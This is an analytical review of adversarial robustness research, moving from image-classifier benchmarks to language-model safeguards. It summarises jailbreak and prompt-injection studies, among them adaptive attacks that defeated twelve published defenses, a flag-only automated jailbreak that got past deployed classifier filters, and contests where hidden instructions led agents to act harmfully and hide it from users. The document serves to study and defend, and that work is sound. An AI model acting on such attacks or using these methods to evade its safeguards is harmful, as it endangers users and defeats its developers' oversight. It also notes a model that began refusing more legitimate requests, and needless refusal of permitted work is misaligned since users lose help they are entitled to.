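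## Whether the standard benchmark tests the right threat

The difficulty of making further progress on the standard CIFAR-10 test matters less if real attackers rarely work under its rules. Researchers may have stalled on a problem that few people need to solve. If so, the stall is poor evidence about how well a useful system could resist attack.

### The case against tiny changes

By 2018, well over fifty papers on defenses had used nearly the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random picture and may change it only slightly. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service where an attacker's changes had to be impossible to notice, and couldn't find a compelling one.

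Most of the attackers they considered have far more freedom. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get it past a copyright filter, but viewers will put up with cropping or a thick border. A spammer can design an image from scratch, so there is no original for it to resemble. A thief with a stolen phone can show its face-recognition camera anything. A subtle attack might go undetected for longer, but an attacker who can't manage that can use an obvious one.

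Papers on defenses often gave the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Computing the right pattern takes expertise, and the pattern may not work on the car's actual model. The attacker could instead knock the sign over, which takes no expertise and works every time. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind blows them down.

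The limit on pixel changes is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but it changes many pixel values by more than the standard test allows.

Gilmer and colleagues also described a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong. The most robust CIFAR-10 model gets 6.4% of unaltered pictures wrong, so this would take about 16 pictures on average, compared with about 200 for the best ordinary model, which gets 0.5% wrong. The robust model is therefore easier to beat with this crude attack.

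Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with his colleagues about how much this matters. He argued that the number of mistakes matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. He wanted developers to estimate how often their system would face an attacker and choose a model accordingly. If a share *a* of inputs comes from attackers, a robust model makes fewer mistakes than an ordinary one when

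a × (gain in accuracy under attack) > (1 − a) × (loss in clean accuracy)

The CIFAR-10 record holder is about 75 points more accurate under attack than the best ordinary model, and 5.9 points less accurate on clean inputs. It therefore makes fewer errors overall if attackers supply more than about 7% of the inputs. If a successful attack does a hundred times as much damage as an ordinary mistake, the threshold for preferring the robust model falls below 0.1%. So even a company that rarely faces attackers could have a good reason to use a robust model, if a successful attack would do it a lot of damage.

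### What attackers do in practice

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), written by researchers from universities and from companies including Meta and Norton, compared the research with practice. It reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine-learning models at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 89% tested only neural networks, 63% focused on images, and 80% used benchmark data.

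Apruzzese and colleagues then looked for such attacks in the real world. According to Apruzzese's slides, they found no case of adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a collection of reports of AI systems going wrong. They also got data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about 9,000 samples. They published screenshots of 100 "evasive" phishing pages but found no evidence that anyone had used adversarial examples against the detector.

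This doesn't show that such attacks never happen. An incident database contains only incidents that somebody noticed and reported. A search that begins with uncertain cases could also miss attacks that leave the model confidently wrong, as the guacamole picture did.

But there is a good economic reason to expect few of these attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that computing an adversarial example isn't the expensive part of an attack. Criminals would also need to build a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving a recognizable mark. He asked why his company should prioritize this threat when many other, more common attacks already get past detection.

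Surveys of people who build these systems give a similar picture. Comissoneru, Swann and Xia (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, drew on interviews with 28 organizations and found that most had no good way to detect or respond to attacks on their models. They also noted that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Tesla had faced such attacks in the previous three years.

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger, anonymous survey of 139 practitioners. Some reported that attackers had fooled their models with altered inputs or tampered with their training data. But practitioners seemed more worried about familiar problems, such as botnets and stolen resources. When they considered an attack irrelevant, it was often because the way they used the model made the attack infeasible.

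Some of this lack of concern may come from ignorance. Only 28.7% of participants said they knew a lot about attacks on machine learning, and those who knew more rated individual attacks as more worrying. The survey doesn't establish how common attacks are, because Grosse and colleagues recruited people through their own contacts and online groups, and participants tended to confuse attacks with ordinary failures.

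The surveys and the phishing study are compatible because "fooling a model" includes many kinds of attack. A spammer who misspells "lottery" to get past a filter is attacking a model just as much as someone who computes a gradient. There is plenty of evidence that people use simple tricks, but very little that criminals use the attacks in the standard test.

More recent work hasn't done much to change this. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks remain impractical against systems that detect network intruders. Outsiders can't see the model's gradients or easily query it, and many features of network traffic depend on one another, so an attacker can't change them freely. But the paper relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for its claim that no real attacker has used gradients, so it doesn't independently confirm that claim.

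Attackers who never compute a gradient may still be able to exploit the same weaknesses. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could make random changes, keep the best one and repeat. AutoAttack's Square attack does much the same with images. The lack of gradient attacks in practice therefore shows what criminals currently find worthwhile, and this could change if the models they attack start protecting something more valuable.

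### The reply that small changes are a necessary first step

The best defense of the standard test is that a model must pass it to pass any harder one. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call robustness to small changes necessary but not sufficient for real robustness. An attacker who can change a picture in any way that preserves its content can also make small changes, so a model that can't handle small changes can't withstand that attacker either.

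The test is also easy to score. A tiny change shouldn't alter the correct label, so researchers can reuse the original label without having anyone check the attacked picture, though a few of these pictures do become invalid. Because such changes are easy to score, Goodfellow and two colleagues had originally treated them as a toy problem and hoped a solution would carry over to other problems. Rando and colleagues conclude that if researchers can't make progress on carefully defined problems, they have "little hope" with the vaguer ones that language models raise.

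The logic is sound if the real attacker is at least as powerful as the one in the test and every mistake that counts in the test also counts in practice. For many systems, at least one of these assumptions is false.

Defense is harder when the attacker can choose the input. The record-holding model on CIFAR-10 misclassifies about a quarter of attacked pictures, so an attacker who can use any picture needs to try about four on average. A score of 75% would therefore provide very little protection against someone who needs only one success, even if that person stays within the limit on pixel changes, and larger changes make defense harder still.

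Hiding a model's weights (its internal numbers) makes the model easier to defend, but by an uncertain amount. An attacker can train a substitute model and find inputs that fool it, which may also fool the real one. The Go adversary, for example, beat two programs it had never trained against. Rando and colleagues warn that secrecy also keeps outside researchers from testing a defense properly, so a system might look secure only because nobody has been able to attack it well. Any protection from secrecy ends if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them.

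Limits on the number of attempts help more predictably. Gilmer and colleagues drew random straight lines across MNIST digits until a robust model misclassified them. The median number of tries was six, so the defense would barely slow an attacker with unlimited tries. If each try had the same chance of working, that chance would be about 11%, and a website that banned users after one failed upload would stop roughly nine in ten attackers. An attacker with a hundred accounts could still get through, so the website would also have to make accounts hard to obtain.

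A system may also need to avoid only a few catastrophic outputs. An image classifier has to label guacamole correctly while never giving that label to a cat, whereas a language model could refuse to explain how to build a bomb in any context. Rando and colleagues discuss this argument but point out that an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that look harmless. Harm is also hard to define, which makes it hard to tell whether a defense has worked. Avoiding a few outputs is therefore easier than classifying images correctly when software can recognize the dangerous output, such as a bank transfer to an unknown account, but it may be harder when the output is free text.

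Developers can also add protection outside the model. A voice assistant can announce each command it receives, so its owner notices if a television advertisement has ordered something. This makes defense easier because the attack has to fool a person too.

Because of these differences, poor scores on the standard test don't mean that every real system will fail. They are more concerning for a reward model, because training optimizes against it over so many attempts.

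### Changing the kind of attack

Defenses against small changes have mostly failed to carry over to other attacks, despite hopes that they would. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defense available for MNIST, an adversarially trained model from Madry and colleagues that nobody had broken under the usual rules. When they changed only the background around each digit, leaving the digit perfectly readable, the model's accuracy fell to 0%.

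One possible reason is that different kinds of robustness conflict. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proved that they can, using the task with one strong clue and many weak ones. In this setup, one attacker may shift every clue slightly, while another may make a large change to a single clue.

- The first attacker takes an example labeled +1 and shifts its weak clues until they look like those of an example labeled −1. The strong clue still usually points to +1.
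- The second attacker takes an example labeled −1 and flips its strong clue. The weak clues still point to −1, but the strong clue now usually points to +1.
- The two altered examples follow exactly the same statistical pattern, so a classifier can't tell which is which. The more often it gets one right, the more often it gets the other wrong.

The error rate averaged over the two attackers is at least 50%, which is no better than guessing, and more data or a larger model can't lower that minimum.

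Tramèr and Boneh then trained models on CIFAR-10 to see how serious the conflict is for real pictures. One attack could change every pixel by up to 4/255, half the limit in the standard test. They paired it with one of two others. The first limits the total change to the picture, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot. The second rotates the picture by up to 30 degrees and moves it by up to 3 pixels. For each picture, the attacker could use whichever attack in the pair worked.

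| Model trained against | Accuracy: small changes or a few large ones | Accuracy: small changes or rotation |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Small changes only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| The other attack only | 53.1% | 0.0% |
| Both attacks | 61.1% | 65.7% |
| Best possible if the two don't conflict | 66.2% | 71.0% |

The last row uses the lower of the two scores that specialized models achieved, each tested against the attack it was trained on. The model trained against both attacks comes within about five points of this limit, while the model trained only on small changes falls about 50 to 60 points short. On real pictures, the conflict between attacks therefore lowers the score much less than leaving one of them out of training does.

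That is encouraging if a developer can list the attacks in advance. But when Tramèr and Boneh combined a smaller rotation with a smaller subsequent change to the pixels, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%, although the model had trained on both kinds of attack. On MNIST, a model trained against three kinds of attack reached only about 50% accuracy, partly because it had learned to mask its gradients.

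The computation their training method needs also grows with each attack on the list. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) proposes a method that needs less computation and doesn't use every kind of attack at once. It describes ordinary adversarial training as overfitting to one kind of change. Language models showed the same overfitting when attackers moved hostile tokens from the end of a text to the beginning.

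The choice of threat model helps explain the stall, because a decade of work on one kind of change produced models that resist little else. But a more realistic threat model wouldn't necessarily have led to faster progress. Gilmer and colleagues suggested using some kinds of change only for testing, not training, which would at least have rewarded defenses that generalize.

### Failures by accident

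Carlini argued that if no adversary can cause a failure, it won't happen by chance either. This must be true within a fixed set of inputs, because if none of them causes a failure, a random choice among them can't cause one.

The argument doesn't cover accidents outside that set. A model that resists every small change to an image's pixels may still fail when someone holds the camera at an angle. An attacker may be able to send a language model any text, so resisting every such attack would also rule out accidents caused by ordinary prompts. But nobody can check every possible prompt, and the failure of known attacks doesn't prove that no attack would work.

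There is also no guarantee that a model with better robust accuracy has fewer accidents, unless its robustness is perfect. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, tested this by measuring probabilistic robustness, which is the chance that a model's answer stays correct when someone changes the input at random. In symbols, if *δ* is a random change to a picture *x* with correct label *y*, it is

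P(f(x + δ) = y)

An adversary needs only one harmful *δ*, however rare, while probabilistic robustness depends on how common the harmful ones are. Zhang and colleagues compared 229 models on seven datasets. The table shows three models with the same 18-layer design, trained on CIFAR-10. The last two columns count only pictures that the model classified correctly without noise. Noise of 0.03 changes each pixel by a random amount of up to 0.03, or about 8/255, on a scale from 0 to 1.

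| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Stays correct with noise of 0.03 | Stays correct with noise of 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 47.07% |
| With random noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 70.48% |
| Adversarial | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% |

AutoAttack fools the ordinary model on every picture, but small random noise changes fewer than 3% of its correct answers. Training with random noise cuts that share to less than 1% but gives no protection against AutoAttack. So a model that an adversary can always fool may still do well when nobody is attacking it.

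Adversarial training gives the best results in both noise columns, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that it provides probabilistic robustness "for free". But it lowers clean accuracy. If we multiply clean accuracy by the share of answers that the noise leaves unchanged, the ordinary model gets about 93% of slightly noisy pictures right, and the adversarially trained model about 84%. With the heavier noise, the figures are about 45% and 80%. So adversarial training prevents accidents overall only if the noise is heavy enough to make up for the lost accuracy.

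A 1% failure rate would still be far too high for many uses. The gap between accidents and attacks is more extreme in the invented task with two spheres, where Gilmer and colleagues report that an adversary could reliably find mistakes in a model with an error rate below one in a hundred million.

Whether that error rate is low enough depends on how often people use the model and how bad a mistake would be. At a rate of one in a hundred million, a billion uses would produce about ten failures. That would be excellent for a photo app but unacceptable if each failure could kill many people.

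Failures this rare are also very hard to measure by random testing. If a model passes all n random tests, the tester can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a hundred million would take about 300 million tests. An adversarial search can find such a failure much faster, so it is useful for preventing accidents too. But finding one failure doesn't show how often it would happen by chance, and developers need both kinds of test to judge whether a model is safe to use.

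## Language-model safeguards in tests and in use

Language models are a good test of whether the stall matters outside image benchmarks, because people attack them every day and their developers work hard to defend them. Rando and colleagues think the situation has become worse, and the full title of their 2026 position paper includes the claim that research on attacking and defending language models "Is Not Making Any Progress". Two of the four authors, Rando and Carlini, work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and one of the strongest known defenses for them.

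### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

It is harder to tell whether an attack has worked on a language model than on an image classifier, where a wrong label is enough to show it. Someone has to decide whether a jailbroken model's answer is harmful, and a person who knows nothing about explosives can't easily tell whether a bomb recipe would work. It is also unclear what should count as an attack. A user who asks a model to repeat a dangerous paragraph has made it produce dangerous text but has learned nothing new. Researchers usually let the attacker type anything, and some also let the attacker retrain the model. Nobody expects an image classifier to withstand retraining, since the attacker could teach it the wrong labels.

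Strong attacks are harder to find automatically for language models than for image classifiers. Automated attacks on image classifiers worked better than anything a person could devise, so defenders could easily produce strong attacks and train against them. With text, Rando and colleagues found that people still did better than the automated methods. Defenders therefore train mostly on attacks already found. Some instead disturb the model's internal activity during training, add a separate classifier, or alter each prompt at random. None of these methods comes with a guarantee like those certification gives for images.

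Safeguards are also hard to evaluate. Researchers usually use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless, and attackers can fool them too. If a defense filters answers with a model that resembles the judge, it can score almost perfectly while letting through every harmful answer that the judge also misses. A model that refuses everything would score perfectly, and no single figure shows how useful a general-purpose model remains with a defense in place. Companies also update their models without saying so, so outsiders often can't repeat a test on the same system.

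Tests of prompt injection avoid one of these difficulties, because they can check whether the model sent the email the attacker wanted. But the attacker can still write anything, and may be able to spread the attack over several steps.

One reply that Rando and colleagues consider is that researchers are struggling because they have moved from a toy problem to real security problems. They accept that this may be why the work looks harder, but they still want the field to study narrower problems on which it can measure progress. Another reply is that newer models are clearly harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues grant that this is probably true of typical attacks, but say the field has "barely improved" security in the worst case, since most models still produce harmful answers under attack.

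This answer divides progress into average-case and worst-case, which leaves out the important possibility that a successful attack still exists but takes much more time and skill to find. Experiments are needed to determine whether this has happened.

### Twelve published defenses under stronger attack

The most discouraging experiments are in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations. They chose 12 recent defenses against jailbreaks or prompt injection. Most of the papers that introduced these defenses had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but their tests typically used a fixed list of known attacks or a general-purpose automated attack run with little computing power.

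Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker. One followed gradients, as attacks on images do. Another was a language model trained by trial and error to write better attacks. A third kept and varied its most promising attempts. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people in an online contest. For each defense, the researchers picked the attacker they thought most likely to succeed, and they gave the automated ones plenty of computing power.

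| How the defense works | Defense | Success rate of automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Trains the model on known or generated attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Puts a separate detector around the model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
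| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Runs a hidden check the attacker can't see | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The twelfth defense, Data Sentinel, gives a model a secret test to see whether a piece of text can distract it. Attackers got past the test every time and made the model do a different task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense.

Tests on fixed lists of attacks had made the defenses look much stronger than they were. Only 2% of the attacks on a standard list worked against MetaSecAlign, compared with 96% of adaptive attacks. For Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, the success rate of fixed attacks was as low as 1%. Researchers also tried both automated search and human contestants on a selection of cases. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and the contestants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

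Researchers found the same pattern when they re-tested image defenses, and Nasr and colleagues think testing practice is now worse than it was in image research a decade ago. They checked every successful attack by hand to make sure it hadn't just exploited a flaw in the scoring, which was sensible given the coding error that exaggerated the collapse of Fort's ensemble.

The results are less informative about how difficult the attacks were. Nasr and colleagues set that question aside because they wanted to know whether each defense worked against an attacker with ample resources. A defense that made attackers work fifty times harder would look like a complete failure in their table. In the attack on the detectors, the attacker also saw each detector's confidence score after every attempt. Someone attacking a commercial system usually learns only whether it blocked the request, which provides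 much less information to guide a search.

The 12 failures don't rule out better defenses either. The defenses used four quite different ideas, which makes it harder to blame a lack of variety. But image researchers had already found that adversarial training gives lasting robustness only when the developer keeps producing new attacks against the model as it learns. Nasr and colleagues concluded that the three defenses that relied on training had used attacks that were too weak or too fixed. They also found that stacking several detectors didn't stop their attacks, though they thought detectors were still worth having against unskilled attackers.

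### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has put much more effort into a single defense than most academic teams can. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two filters around a language model, one that reads the user's prompt and one that reads the answer as the model writes it. To train the filters, the developer writes a "constitution", a list of what the model may and may not help with in some dangerous subject, and uses a language model to produce many example prompts and answers that follow or break these rules. When a new threat appears, the developer can change the constitution and generate new training data.

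Anthropic's main concern was universal jailbreaks, methods that work on most of the forbidden requests in a subject. These are more dangerous than a trick that works on one question, because building a weapon requires answers to many. People spent 3,700 hours attacking the first version of the filters and found one universal jailbreak, according to *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026). But the filters added 23% to the computation needed to run the model and blocked 0.38% of real traffic.

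*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. Further testing had shown that the first version was weak because neither filter saw the whole conversation. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless text, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it made no sense without the question.

These attacks can also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a test of difficult science questions, but it scored 49% with one attack wrapped around the questions and 32.3% with another. An attacker who got past the filters this way would therefore have a much worse assistant. Cunningham and colleagues found the wide gap between the two attacks worrying, because it suggested that somebody could find an attack that reduced the model's capability less.

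They rebuilt the system in several steps:

- A single "exchange" classifier reads the answer together with the prompt. This was harder to fool but needed 50% more computation than the old pair.
- A cheaper classifier then screens every conversation first and sends only suspicious ones to the expensive classifier. The cheap one can afford to be too suspicious, because it doesn't block anyone by itself.
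- In the final version, a linear probe does the first screening. It takes a weighted sum of numbers that the protected model has already computed while writing its answer.

The probe costs almost nothing. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. It also makes different mistakes from the separate classifier, so combining them works better than using either alone. In conversations that the probe finds suspicious, the final score is

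0.55 × (probe score) + 0.45 × (classifier score)

Training the probe required some care. It has to judge an answer while the model is still writing, but each training example has only one label, for the whole conversation. If two conversations begin in the same harmless way and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would teach the probe to find the shared beginning half suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the score z over 16 tokens at a time and weighted the training error at each position t by

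exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_s), summed over all positions s

This puts most of the weight where the probe's harm score is already high. The probe can score the harmless beginning as harmless without penalty, but a confident false alarm brings a large penalty.

Paid attackers tested four versions by trying to get answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a "high-risk" weakness if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

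| Version | Computation, relative to the old pair | Real requests refused | High-risk weaknesses found | Weaknesses per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of filters | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 8.8 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 |
| Final version with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 |

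The reduction in computation is large and well established. Refusals fell from the originally reported 0.38% to 0.05%, but less of that drop is due to the new design than it seems, because Anthropic's newer build of the old pair had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

The gain in robustness is less certain, because the final version's figure is based on only one discovered weakness. At the old pair's rate, people would have found about 3.7 weaknesses in 198,000 attempts. If weaknesses turn up independently, there is about a 12% chance of finding one or none even with no improvement. However, no one got all eight answers from the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours of attack, while four attacks on the old pair did so after an average of 27 hours of work.

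According to a footnote, the paid attackers also found no way to get all eight answers from the third version, which used two classifiers in sequence. Experts outside the program then found universal jailbreaks for it, though they needed "substantial effort and automated tools". So the paid attackers' failure to find an attack on the final version is weak evidence that none exists.

A few months later, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reported an attack that defeated Anthropic's deployed filters. The paper tested several jailbreaks with 25 harmful biology prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. An automated attack called boundary point jailbreaking got 92% to 100% of the prompts past the newest deployed classifier, and the models lost less than 5% of their capability. Cunningham and colleagues had worried about this combination. The attack probably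 defeated their final design or a close successor, because the classifier in the test was an exchange classifier and they had described their final version as the one guarding Sonnet 4.5.

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* introduced the attack in February 2026. Earlier successes against these filters all depended on human ingenuity, and earlier automated attacks needed more information than a commercial system reveals. The new attack requires only a record of whether the system flagged each attempt. This weakens developers' hope that a shortage of skilled attackers would limit the damage. But the attack's dependence on flags may help defenders, since an account that repeatedly triggers the filter should be easy to notice.

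Because the attack is automated and works on real systems, developers can also run it on a new filter before release. This partly addresses Carlini's main worry about language models, which was that nobody could test a defense as quickly and thoroughly as he could for images.

### How long an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how long it takes to jailbreak them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems that came out six months apart. For each, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would get the system to answer requests about biological misuse. The earlier system took 10 minutes, because a publicly known jailbreak worked on it. The later one required a new jailbreak and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

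This change is much larger than the doubling that Redwood achieved with its injury classifier. But it comes from comparing only two systems on one of the most heavily defended subjects, and the institute doesn't present it as a general trend. Simple, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some systems from the same period, and the same model could be far easier to break on other subjects. The institute also saw much less progress on models whose weights are public, since anyone can retrain them or switch off their filters.

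The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. The jailbroken models answered nearly as accurately as a similar model with no safeguards, so even the strongest safeguards had only delayed an expert. The seven-hour delay was shorter than the two days Carlini allowed himself to judge an image defense, though the institute says a novice would take far longer.

Systems seem to differ mainly because some developers put more work into defending them. More capable models weren't reliably safer. Across the models in one large contest, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). In some cases a more capable model may be easier to attack, because it can process a language or code that its filter can't. This is a practical version of the theorem that a filter with less computing power than the model can't catch every disguised request. Anthropic's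 probe may help here because it reads the protected model's internal computations, but the later attack shows that it isn't a complete defense.

If robustness depends mostly on effort, then more money and staff can improve it. This would weaken the claim that robustness research is intractable, even though every system still failed.

### Public contests

Gray Swan, a security firm, has run two large contests to test how models hold up against a wider range of attackers than the small group of experts at a government institute. Both contests mostly concerned agents, language models that can take actions such as sending messages or making purchases.

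The first contest ran for a month in spring 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. Only about 3% of the attempts succeeded (more than 62,000), but every model eventually broke every kind of rule in the contest. Attacks hidden in material that the agent read had an average success rate of 27.1% per session, compared with 5.7% for direct requests from a user.

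The organizers then collected 4,700 of the best attacks and replayed them on 19 models, including some that hadn't taken part. With one attempt per rule, the models broke between 20% and 60% of the rules. With ten, most models broke nearly all of them. The results show that being new gives a model little protection, since a criminal can also reuse attacks that worked on other models. They don't show what a random attacker could do, because the replayed attacks had all already succeeded at least once.

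*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest that tested only attacks using hidden instructions. In most scenarios the attacker had to get the agent to do something harmful and keep the agent's final reply from revealing it to the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

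The difference between those models matters to an attacker, who would need about 12 attempts on average to break the weakest and about 200 to break the strongest, assuming a constant success rate. Still, contestants broke all 13, and successful attacks on each model kept rising in proportion to attempts. If each model had only a few weaknesses, successes should have become rarer as contestants found them.

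The contest was easier than most real attacks because participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, but harder because they got only one message to the agent and couldn't adapt to its reply. A small number of participants accounted for a disproportionate share of the successes, so the average success rate doesn't show how much attackers differed in skill. Dziemian and colleagues found some attack strategies that worked on 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models, so one skilled person's discovery could help many less skilled attackers.

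### The newest models

Developers' own figures show more improvement. Companies publish many of these figures in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The International AI Safety Report (2025) found that prompt-injection success rates fell overall during 2025, and they seem to have kept falling since.

Anthropic released the best recent results with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. On a prompt-injection test from Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time with up to 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Recent progress has been uneven across companies. The figures, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), show that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had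 hardly improved on the 20.8% for GPT-5.5.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* says Anthropic also reports that no attack succeeded across 129 scenarios in which Opus 5 controlled a web browser. This is an excellent result, but it is too early to call the problem solved. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of what real attackers do, zero failures in 129 would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2.3%. Real attackers will also look for scenarios that the test left out.

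An attack's success rate depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. In an earlier Gray Swan test of Claude Opus 4.5, one strong attack worked 4.7% of the time, but the rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, a hundred attempts would succeed at least once 99% of the time, so some targets must have been much tougher than others. This is good news for the developer, but it also means that nobody can predict how well a model will resist a persistent attacker from the success rate of a single attempt. The figures for Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 come from different tests, so the fall from 4.7% to 0.2% doesn't measure progress between them.

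Attacks that unfold over a conversation can have a similar effect. VentureBeat reports that in an independent test by the security company Promptfoo, jailbreaks of GPT-5.2 succeeded 4.3% of the time at first and 78.5% over several turns. It adds that OpenAI's system card had no comparable figures.

OpenAI reports that its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's set of cyberattack jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra is "significantly more robust" to prompt injection, but gives no success rates. It says the company checks that jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing no longer work and also runs new automated attacks, but it doesn't say how long an expert needs to find a new jailbreak.

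A model can also resist more attacks by refusing more often. When Anthropic tested cyber requests to its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. By contrast, OpenAI says that Astra handles unsafe requests better and refuses harmless ones less often. Evaluators need to measure both kinds of mistake, complying with malicious requests and refusing legitimate ones, to tell whether a model has become better at recognizing attacks or only more cautious.

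These gains are probably real, since they appear in an outside firm's tests as well as the developers' own. But outsiders have had only about two months to attack Opus 5 and one month to attack Astra. Anthropic's filters also looked strong in January 2026, but by May researchers had published an attack that got nearly every prompt past them.

### Three measures of progress

Much of the disagreement about language models comes from using the word "progress" for three different measurements. The first is the success rate on a fixed test, which shows how well a model resists a particular collection of attacks. The second is how much time, skill or computing power an expert needs to find an attack that works. The third is whether any successful attack exists.

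The UK AI Security Institute's two systems show how they can come apart:

| Measure | Earlier system | System released six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test: does a publicly known jailbreak work? | Yes | Apparently not |
| Cost: how long does an expert need? | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| Existence: is there a universal jailbreak? | Yes | Yes |

The second system is clearly better on the first two rows. The institute doesn't report trying every public jailbreak on it, but its expert had to develop a new one. The last row is unchanged. On this evidence, a company could truthfully announce a great improvement, though a critic could truthfully answer that the system is still broken. Rando and colleagues' title fits the last row, but the word "any" is too strong once the effort an attack takes is also considered.

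Fixed tests are the weakest evidence for either side. They are easy to run and repeat, so they are useful for catching a model that has become worse. But MetaSecAlign's jump from 2% to 96% shows that a low score on a fixed test can be almost useless for predicting how well a determined attacker will do.

Anyone arguing that robustness research is a poor investment would need to show that more work no longer makes systems harder to attack. Evidence from deployed systems suggests that it still does. The effort needed for an attack rose about fortyfold between the institute's two systems, and the systems that had received the most work were the hardest to break. Automation could undo some of this by making attacks easier, but it is still hard to conclude from these figures that further work is useless.

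The argument against relying on robustness depends on whether a successful attack exists within reach of whatever is searching for it. Some successful attack probably exists among all possible prompts for every large model, but that would matter little if nothing could ever find it. For a chatbot, the searcher might be an expert with a few days to spare. For a reward model, it is the training process, which makes far more attempts than any person could.

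A small probability of success per attempt is much less reassuring in the second case. Paid attackers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's final version. At that rate, ten million attempts would find about 50. That number is only illustrative, because a training process wouldn't search the way a person does. But an alignment plan that fails after a single exploited weakness would need a far lower rate than any of these tests can demonstrate.

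## How much has been tried, and what failure so far implies

More than a decade without success suggests that adversarial robustness is a very hard problem, but the evidence is weaker if researchers have done little work on it or have mostly repeated earlier attempts.

### Counting the effort

Carlini kept a public list of papers on adversarial examples, which had 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in September 2025. A research group then trained a classifier on his list to pick out newer papers (Waseda University, *New pages*). By September 1, 2026, this continuation had added 2,806 papers, including 226 from August, bringing the total to about 16,500.

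Most of these papers are not attempts to make a model robust. Many describe attacks, and others cover related subjects such as tampering with training data. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) gives a rough idea of the balance between attack and defense papers by counting how many of each are cited in surveys of the field. By its count, a general survey from 2018 cites 40 attack papers and 22 defense papers, while a 2025 survey of jailbreak filters cites 35 attack papers and 58 defense papers.

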